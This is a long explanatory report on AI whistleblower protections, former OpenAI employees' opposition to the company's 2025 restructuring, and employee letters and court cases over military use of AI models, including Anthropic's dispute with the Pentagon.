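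Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would protect people who report security weaknesses in AI, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

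A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies. An employer could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights. That would have stopped OpenAI from using its exit agreements to prevent a former researcher from warning Congress, although the company could still have used them against public criticism.

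The bill went to the Senate committee that handles labour matters, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it there in July 2026. That month, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) found that the bill met most of the requirements for a strong AI whistleblower law but might not cover outside evaluators hired to test models or employees who report breaches of state AI law. Leaving out those employees would matter a great deal in California, where many of the rules an AI company might break are state rules.

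### An engineer reports a skipped test

An engineer at a large California AI developer might learn that her colleagues skipped a test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. No law directly requires that test.

Her position depends first on what the company has promised. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. If the company commits in its framework to running this test before every release, skipping it violates SB 53, and she can report that to the attorney general whatever her job is. She is also protected if she reports that the company published a false claim that it ran the test.

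If the company never promised the test and says nothing false about it, she has no breach to report. Then it matters whether she is a covered employee. An engineer who runs the biological tests is almost certainly covered, but one who maintains the computing cluster may not be.

The engineer must also have reason to believe there is a specific and substantial danger, and a skipped test mainly shows that the company doesn't know whether there is one. Her case would be stronger if the previous model had come close to giving useful help with a weapon, or if early results for the new one were worrying. British law may require her to think a disaster probable, but California's does not, so she might meet its standard of a "foreseeable and material" risk even if she put the chance at 5%.

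Under SB 53, an employee may use the internal reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that she could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the law if the company punishes her.

New York's law, or the federal bill if Congress passed it, would not require her to hold a safety role or predict 50 casualties, but she would still have to identify a specific danger. EU law might help her more, because the AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them for systemic risks. Skipping an important test could breach that duty, regardless of what the company had promised. However, an engineer employed in California might have difficulty claiming protection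 under the EU's whistleblower directive, since each member state applies it through its own law.

An outside contractor who discovered the same omission would be worse off in California, since neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects her. Companies often use contractors to test models, so this gap affects some of the people most likely to notice a missing test.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. If a framework lists each test, any employee can report that the company missed one, but a breach is harder to identify if the framework promises only "appropriate evaluation". Companies must publish a justification when they materially change their framework, which discourages sudden changes but does not stop them from writing a vague one at the start.

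### Whether the law protects signing a letter

Suppose the engineer reports the skipped test to the attorney general and also signs an open letter about it. SB 53 protects the report, but it does not explicitly protect disclosures to the public, even when danger is imminent. If the company dismissed her, it would probably say that it did so because she had published confidential information, a defence it would not have without the letter. She could still win if her report contributed to the decision and the company could not prove that it would have dismissed her for the letter alone.

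Whistleblower law offered little protection to the 15 OpenAI employees who supported SB 1047, because asking a governor to sign a bill doesn't require disclosing anything confidential. But sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers from controlling their employees' political activities or using the threat of dismissal to influence them. California's Supreme Court has interpreted political activity to include publicly supporting a cause, so the employees were probably well protected, provided they made clear that they were not speaking for OpenAI.

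Federal labour law offers some protection in every state. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act lets employees act together over pay and working conditions, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court held that this can include appeals to lawmakers. The Right to Warn letter was partly about contracts and retaliation, so employees who signed something similar would have a reasonable claim to protection. That claim would be harder to make for a letter about what a model might do to the public. The Act also excludes supervisors, and many senior researchers manage other people.

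### How far employees influenced these laws

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that the state Senate approved SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The Right to Warn letter appeared later, so it did not prompt the bill, but it helped supporters argue for the bill's whistleblower clause. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) cited employees' accounts of reckless development as a reason to protect whistleblowers. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had already endorsed the employees' letter in June, so they were not independent readers whom it had persuaded.

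*How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes the protections in SB 53 as a response to concerns raised by employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those concerns plausibly explain why the subject was on the agenda, but they had less influence on the final text. SB 53 does not forbid companies to ban former employees from criticising them in public, the practice that started the argument in May 2024. The late amendments followed the companies' concerns much more closely than the employees'.

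The federal bill has the clearest connection to the former OpenAI employees. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, mentions that he wrote to Altman in 2024 about OpenAI's allegedly illegal non-disclosure agreements. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* also cites restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. Grassley's concern about contracts is closer to the Securities and Exchange Commission complaint and the documents Vox published than to the Right to Warn letter's wider argument about AI risk. Specific evidence of the agreements OpenAI had made people sign probably influenced him more than the number of people who supported any letter.

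Lawmakers might have protected AI whistleblowers without hearing from these employees, since similar laws already covered aviation, railways and other dangerous industries. But the employees gave them evidence that AI companies had silenced people, and that evidence remained useful after the letters' immediate campaigns ended. On 2 December 2025 whistleblower groups cited the June 2024 letter in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which asked Congress not to override state protections. Nine days later President Donald Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not repeal California's SB 53, but that law does not apply where federal law overrides it.

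## Former employees against OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would no longer control the business. Former employees, trying to hold the company to charity law, opposed the plan in a court brief and a letter to two state attorneys general in April 2025, and in a letter to OpenAI that August. OpenAI had agreed in May to leave the nonprofit in control, and in October the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead.

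### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but donations could not pay for the computing power it needed. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, with safeguards to stop them from taking over. The nonprofit's board managed the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their own returns. The subsidiary capped investors' profits and owed everything above the cap to the nonprofit. If OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), the nonprofit would decide what to do with it. Altman listed these safeguards to Congress in May 2023 as reasons to trust that the company would keep to its mission.

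On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would exchange its interest for some of the shares and hire staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI wrote that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors on this scale wanted conventional equity. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

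Investors had already pressed OpenAI to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI said in a court filing, quoted in the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), that investors in recent funding rounds had insisted on terms that would release them from some commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if it failed to do so. They had reportedly disliked nonprofit control since the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. The staff letter that month had brought Altman back but left the nonprofit with the power to dismiss him again, which the December plan would have removed.

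Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, objected to the restructuring almost immediately. He worried that a well-funded nonprofit doing good works elsewhere would give the corporation too much freedom to become a "normal company" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives*, 2024).

### Why two states could block the plan

State attorneys general act for a charity's beneficiaries because a charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and the people it exists to help are usually too numerous and scattered to go to court. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so both states' attorneys general had authority to review its restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative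 of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. If OpenAI's directors gave up control of the business in a way that threatened the charity's purpose, Attorney General Kathy Jennings of Delaware or Attorney General Rob Bonta of California could ask a court to stop them.

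The plan would also have reduced the authority of the attorneys general. They supervise charities, and they had power over OpenAI's business only because a charity ran it. Under Delaware law, only significant shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. Not for Private Gain (2025) pointed out in a follow-up letter that, more than a decade after the law passed, no reported case showed shareholders enforcing such a purpose.

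Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after hearing news of the plan. That was more than two months before OpenAI published it.

### The brief in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning the charitable mission he had helped to fund. On 11 April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to accept an amicus brief from 12 former employees who supported Musk's position. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists all 12, most of whom had worked on AI safety or policy. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Jacob Hilton, who had signed the Right to Warn letter.

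The former employees argued in their filing, quoted by NBC San Diego, that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up its controlling role. Musk's lawyers could make that argument themselves, but the former employees could also describe how OpenAI had used its structure to recruit and reassure staff. They wrote that OpenAI was now betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company.

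Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, developed this claim in a three-page declaration about OpenAI's Charter. In this 2018 statement of principles, the company promised, among other things, to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Markov wrote that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew about the exit agreements, and was therefore probably misleading them about the Charter too. He called the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted and kept idealistic people without restraining the company.

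Markov knew what had persuaded him to work at OpenAI, but he had less basis for saying what its leaders intended, because he inferred one deception from another. OpenAI may have meant the Charter sincerely in 2018 and found it inconvenient later, in which case it broke a promise but had not intended to deceive anyone. Markov also worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

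OpenAI had described its recruitment very differently in the court filing that also mentioned investors, writing that its structure made it harder to attract and keep skilled staff because competitors could offer ordinary shares. Both accounts may be right about different people. A researcher worried about safety might have joined because a nonprofit was in charge, while an engineer comparing two offers might have preferred the one with simpler equity.

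In reply to the brief, OpenAI said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked. The assurance did not address their objection, which was that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would close. The comparison with Anthropic was a better argument, and Not for Private Gain answered it in a footnote a few days later, arguing that a commercial company might in principle build AGI responsibly, but that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard and had repeatedly benefited from being a charity.

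Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. In a footnote to her ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss, she wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues those motions raised. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the footnote. On such a motion, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim, so outsiders' evidence is of little use. She had earlier accepted briefs from Delaware's attorney general and the advocacy group Encode. Encode filed its brief at a different stage, when the court was deciding whether to halt the restructuring while the case continued.

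The post also raises a problem with the substance of the brief. Musk's case depended largely on what he and the other founders had promised each other when OpenAI was starting. The Charter may have come too late to show what those promises were, and evidence of what employees relied on does not show what Musk relied on. The claim about recruitment, the most original part of the brief, was the least useful to this court.

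### The letter to the attorneys general

Attorneys general reviewing a charity can gather facts themselves, so they were a more suitable audience for what former employees knew. "Not for Private Gain" went to Bonta and Jennings on 17 April 2025. It reached OpenAI's board the following Tuesday, as NBC DFW reported, and was published the next day. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* reported more than 30 signatories. Ten were former OpenAI employees, five of whom had also joined the brief. Others included Lessig and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

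The argument begins with the wording of OpenAI's purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose but is not the purpose itself, a distinction OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had drawn in 2019. Raising money or overtaking a rival therefore counts in favour of a restructuring only if humanity would be better off as a result.

The signatories rejected the argument that humanity would be better off if OpenAI reached AGI before its competitors. They said the main thing distinguishing OpenAI from those competitors was its legal duty to put humanity first, which the plan would remove. They doubted that the company's record gave any other reason to prefer it, citing reports of rushed safety tests, the broken promise of computing power for Jan Leike's team and the restrictive exit agreements. They also rejected the argument that OpenAI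 had to beat China, because other American companies were at the frontier and a nonprofit could offer them its researchers and computers.

The former employees argued that no price could make up for losing control. They wrote that a nonprofit created to make nuclear technology safe would have no reason to sell control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spend the proceeds on other good causes. They also argued that OpenAI's promise of "one of the best resourced non-profits in history" was less generous than it sounded, because the nonprofit already had a valuable economic interest in the subsidiary, which the plan would convert into shares. OpenAI, they said, had put no value on the control the nonprofit would give up.

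The letter is weaker on what would happen if the attorneys general blocked the plan. OpenAI's Charter states that the company must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society. If investors had refused to finance a company controlled by a nonprofit, the nonprofit might have kept full control of a business that no longer had that influence. The signatories conceded that competitive position might indirectly serve the mission. Investors had demanded a simpler capital structure, citing the unfamiliar profit caps, but the signatories pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why meeting that demand required the nonprofit to give up control.

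The signatories wanted the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI and stop the restructuring. They also wanted the attorneys general to ensure that the nonprofit's board had the staff, expertise and information to stand up to managers, and to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, told the Associated Press (via MarketBeat) that he was ultimately worried about who would own and control the technology once it existed.

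### OpenAI's May decision and the objections to it

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder. Bret Taylor, the chairman, wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from "civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. In a letter to employees, Altman confirmed that the profit caps would be removed, writing that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many AGI companies.

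A week later, Hedley and four of the other campaigners sent the follow-up letter. They called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction" but objected that OpenAI had not said what control would involve. Under the existing structure, the nonprofit managed the business, but a controlling shareholder can usually do little more than elect and remove directors.

The campaigners argued that letting the nonprofit elect the corporation's directors would not be enough, because Delaware law requires those directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. If the board released a profitable model that the nonprofit considered too dangerous, the nonprofit could replace the directors, but the new ones would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same decision. The campaigners therefore asked the attorneys general to require a clause in the corporation's founding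 certificate placing the mission above all other interests. They also wanted either stronger powers for the nonprofit or some other independent means of enforcing that priority.

### The August 2025 letter

By August OpenAI had published few details of its restructuring. On 4 August more than 100 people and organisations, including nine former OpenAI team members, published an open letter asking the company seven questions. Encode (2025) announced the letter on behalf of its organisers. These were the people who led the writing of "Not for Private Gain"; The Midas Project, a watchdog group; and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofit, philanthropic and labour organisations. Futurism's *Demand and Deliver* named Hilton and the former director Helen Toner among the signatories.

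They asked whether OpenAI would keep its legal duty to put the mission first, what power the nonprofit would have, and whether its directors stood to gain financially. They also asked about the profit caps, the commercial use of AGI, the Charter, and the agreement under which the nonprofit ran its subsidiary. The letter did not demand a particular structure. It argued that OpenAI's mission made everyone its legal beneficiary, and that beneficiaries needed this information to judge whether the company was meeting its obligations.

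The request was modest, and OpenAI would have found it awkward to reject in principle. But the signatories could not force OpenAI to answer. The attorneys general could already get the information in private, so they did not need OpenAI to publish it.

### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after Jennings and Bonta conditionally agreed not to object. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions in their agreements with the company.

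| | December 2024 plan | April 2025 letter | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit would hold shares without controlling the business | Nonprofit keeps control | Nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, but no longer manages the business |
| Duty to the mission | Directors would balance it against other interests | Mission comes before every other goal | Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security, and balance interests elsewhere |
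| Profit caps | Unstated, though investors reportedly wanted them removed | Keep them | Removed; nonprofit holds 26% of the shares and a warrant for more |
| Safety authority | None for the nonprofit | A board with the expertise, staff and information to challenge managers | A nonprofit committee can require safeguards or halt a release |
| Enforcement | Shareholders only | Attorneys general, among others, can enforce the duty to the mission | Attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's duties and the agreed conditions |
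| Ownership of AGI | The corporation, by default | The nonprofit or a similar body | No special right for the nonprofit |

The campaigners did best on safety. The clause requiring directors to consider only the mission meets the objection in their May letter, because a new director can't cite shareholders' interests as a reason to release a dangerous model. But the clause applies only to safety and security, so directors deciding how to lobby on an AI bill, for example, may still weigh profit against the mission.

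The attorneys general also gained regular contact with OpenAI. Its senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least quarterly, and the company must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights. The attorneys general may hire experts, at OpenAI's expense, to assess such a transaction. Before 2025 they had broader authority over the business in theory, but no regular process for using it.

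Removing the profit caps could cost the nonprofit a great deal or benefit it, depending on how successful OpenAI becomes. The actual caps are secret, but suppose investors had put in $10 billion and could receive at most ten times that, or $100 billion. If the business distributed $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $900 billion under the caps but only $260 billion as a 26% owner. If the business distributed just $100 billion, the nonprofit could receive nothing under the caps but would receive $26 billion as a 26% owner. The caps protected the public's share if AGI produced extraordinary wealth, which was the case OpenAI's founders had worried about most.

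The nonprofit might recover some of that loss through the warrant, which gives it additional shares if the corporation's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that the deadline would also give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed, when its safety committee is supposed to be ready to delay a release.

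The attorneys general required the corporation to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not for Private Gain quoted an attorney in Jennings's office, who told the Financial Times that this was "one of the key concessions". Markov had complained that the Charter restrained nobody. The campaigners say its promise to help a careful rival still does not legally bind the corporation, because it does not appear in the founding certificate.

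The terms also answered most of the questions in the August letter, though often in ways the signatories disliked. Some information remained private, including the value of the warrant and a September 2024 document describing the safety committee's powers. Not for Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### The verdict in Musk v. OpenAI

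Musk's lawsuit reached trial in 2026. He sought the removal of Altman and Brockman and up to $134 billion in what he called ill-gotten gains, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He also asked the court to undo the 2025 restructuring, which would have reopened the terms the attorneys general had negotiated.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to claim breach of charitable trust and two to claim unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the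 case.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) later reported that his company xAI had appealed to the same court, but in a separate trade-secrets dispute with OpenAI.

The former employees' brief affected neither the ruling that sent the case to trial nor the verdict. One of the 12, Rosie Campbell, testified at the trial, and a court can consider facts from testimony that it would not take from an amicus brief. But the jury answered only the questions about timing, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or misled its staff about the Charter. The attorneys general can still enforce their own agreements with the company.

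### Why OpenAI changed its plan

The attorneys general had the most influence, because OpenAI could not safely complete the restructuring over their objection. Jennings's office says OpenAI changed course in May 2025 after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Regulators have an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI's own announcement supports this account.

The letters did not cause the attorneys general to get involved, since Jennings's review was already six months old. She had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction. Any competent lawyer for the state would have noticed that a charity was about to give up control of its main asset. The attorneys general would therefore probably have challenged the December plan even without hearing from former employees.

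Musk's lawsuit and his attempts to gain control of OpenAI probably mattered too. In February 2025, two months before the letter, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk, so OpenAI had its own reason to strengthen the nonprofit's vote. The lawsuit also made useful documents public. "Not for Private Gain" quotes a 2015 email to Musk, filed as an exhibit to his complaint, in which Altman suggested that some sort of nonprofit should hold the technology for the world.

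Investors, who pushed for the restructuring, got ordinary shares and an end to the caps on their returns, but the nonprofit kept the power to choose directors. This outcome supports the letter's point that OpenAI could simplify its finances without ending nonprofit control. However, the nonprofit's control became considerably narrower, so the outcome does not show that investors would have accepted the old structure.

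The former employees are more likely to have influenced the details than to have started the change. When Taylor thanked "civic leaders", he could have meant them, EyesOnOpenAI, which had lobbied Bonta separately, or people OpenAI had chosen to consult. The April letter reached the board only 13 days before the announcement, so it may have had some influence, but a change of this size probably began earlier. Events in the following months are better evidence of influence. In May the campaigners asked for a mission-first clause in the founding certificate, and by October it contained one covering safety and security. The attorneys general may have thought of it independently, and only their private records could show whether the campaigners' letter prompted it.

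## Letters on military use of AI

Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote at least four letters about military contracts between May 2024 and April 2026, and none of them stopped a contract. Unlike the former employees who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, who could appeal to two state regulators, these staff had no regulator to turn to, because selling AI to the armed forces is legal and the customer was the government.

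### The DeepMind letter of May 2024

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained a promise that the military would never use their technology. An independent ethics board was supposed to oversee its use, but TIME reported that the board met only once before Google replaced it with the company-wide AI Principles. Those principles did not rule out sales to armed forces. Google Cloud later sold DeepMind's technology to governments, including Israel's defence ministry.

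Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024. They wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and create a governance body to prevent military use in future. They wrote that the letter was not about any particular conflict.

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting in June. She said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers had to obey its terms of service. But the signatories worried about what customers might do with technology DeepMind had built for other purposes. Several Google workers told TIME that the company could see little of what governments did on its cloud, which would make the terms hard to enforce. Google said its contract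 with Israel was not directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. By August, Google had met none of the three demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement and, according to Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), later insisted that the principles had not changed. Turner, a research scientist who resigned in 2026, understood the new test to be whether the benefits of a use substantially outweigh its harms. He objected that a principle should commit a company in advance, so that the company cannot later argue its way out. The change also weakened the position of employees who signed letters after 2024, because they could no longer accuse Google of breaking its own rules and had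 to argue that the rules were wrong.

### Anthropic's two refusals

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It allowed the armed forces to use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The agreement prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control.

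That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

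The word "lawful" did not satisfy Anthropic because a contract that forbids only unlawful surveillance would still let agencies use AI to profile people from purchased data. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that US agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI. Someone's location history or shopping records may reveal little on their own, but a model could combine such records for millions of people into detailed profiles.

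Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label is meant to guard against sabotage, and the government had previously applied it only to foreign companies. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security and forced Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

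Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business, though he later backed down on that part, according to Turner.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, and on 27 August she granted it judgment on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. She wrote that the government's conduct undermined its claim to fear sabotage, because Hegseth had considered treating Claude as essential only days earlier,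 and his department kept negotiating with Anthropic after blacklisting it.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other statute, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in Lin's case covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the one in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive. In his view, Anthropic did so when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks.

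The two judges also focused on different facts. Lin noted that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them once the Pentagon was running Claude. Katsas focused on what Anthropic could do through training, and wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

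The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

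### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As Anthropic's deadline approached, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of both companies criticised the Pentagon's negotiating tactics in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and "autonomously killing people without human oversight". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reproduces the demand.

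The Decoder reported an early count of 175 signatories at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI. By the morning of 2 March, 691 current Google employees and 96 current OpenAI employees had signed, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that the total later reached nearly 1,000.

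The signatories were trying to solve a problem that no company could solve alone. A developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms loses the contract to a rival, so each has a reason to accept even if all of them would prefer the limits. A joint refusal would remove that reason, but each company has to believe the others will refuse too. The nearly 1,000 employees who signed could not guarantee that their employers would refuse. They also came from only two companies, and Turner conceded that xAI would have supplied its model whatever Google and OpenAI did.

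The request that the companies "continue" refusing also did not fully fit Google's position. Turner told colleagues on 26 February that Google had reportedly already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified Pentagon work.

### The brief by employees of rival companies

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief in support of Anthropic on 9 March, within hours of its lawsuits. The best-known signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. They were persuasive on that point because their employers stood to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion.

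They also filed a brief in the Washington case on 13 March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The briefs had no clear effect on either result. Lin relied mostly on the government's own documents and conduct, and the Washington case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Many others also supported Anthropic, including retired military officers, technology trade associations and 149 former judges.

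The brief may have had more effect on the Pentagon's talks with Google. In a passage Turner quotes, The New York Times reported on 18 March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018 after staff protests. A former official said that Google employees' part in the brief had added to concern that the company might pull out again. Turner believes he contributed to the hesitation, since he recruited eight of the brief's 18 signatories from DeepMind and also approached Dean. At most, the brief delayed the deal, which Google signed in April.

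### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits and said its contract protected them, but it accepted the "all lawful use" wording that Anthropic had rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (Nolan). Some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

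It is hard to tell how much the renegotiation achieved because OpenAI has published only part of the contract. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan in May that the renegotiated contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but he cautioned that unpublished clauses might undermine this. Altman had a commercial reason to apologize and was responding to customers as well as staff, so the joint letter deserves only part of the credit.

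### Google's classified agreement

In April 2026, press reports indicated that Google was close to letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 560 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to refuse all classified work. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that the signatories included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. Their number soon passed 600, and a DeepMind researcher put it at around a thousand by early May.

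They wanted Google to refuse classified work, whereas the signatories of the joint letter had objected only to two uses. They reasoned that classified networks are not connected to the public internet, so a customer could use Gemini for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without Google's employees knowing. If Google cannot see whether a customer keeps to a limit, it can enforce one only by refusing the work. But refusing would also have ruled out uses that many signatories might have accepted. Turner thought the line was in the wrong place but signed because he preferred it to no line.

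News broke on 27 April that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful purpose". The contract adds that the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Bullock read the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both thought Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's, based on the available evidence.

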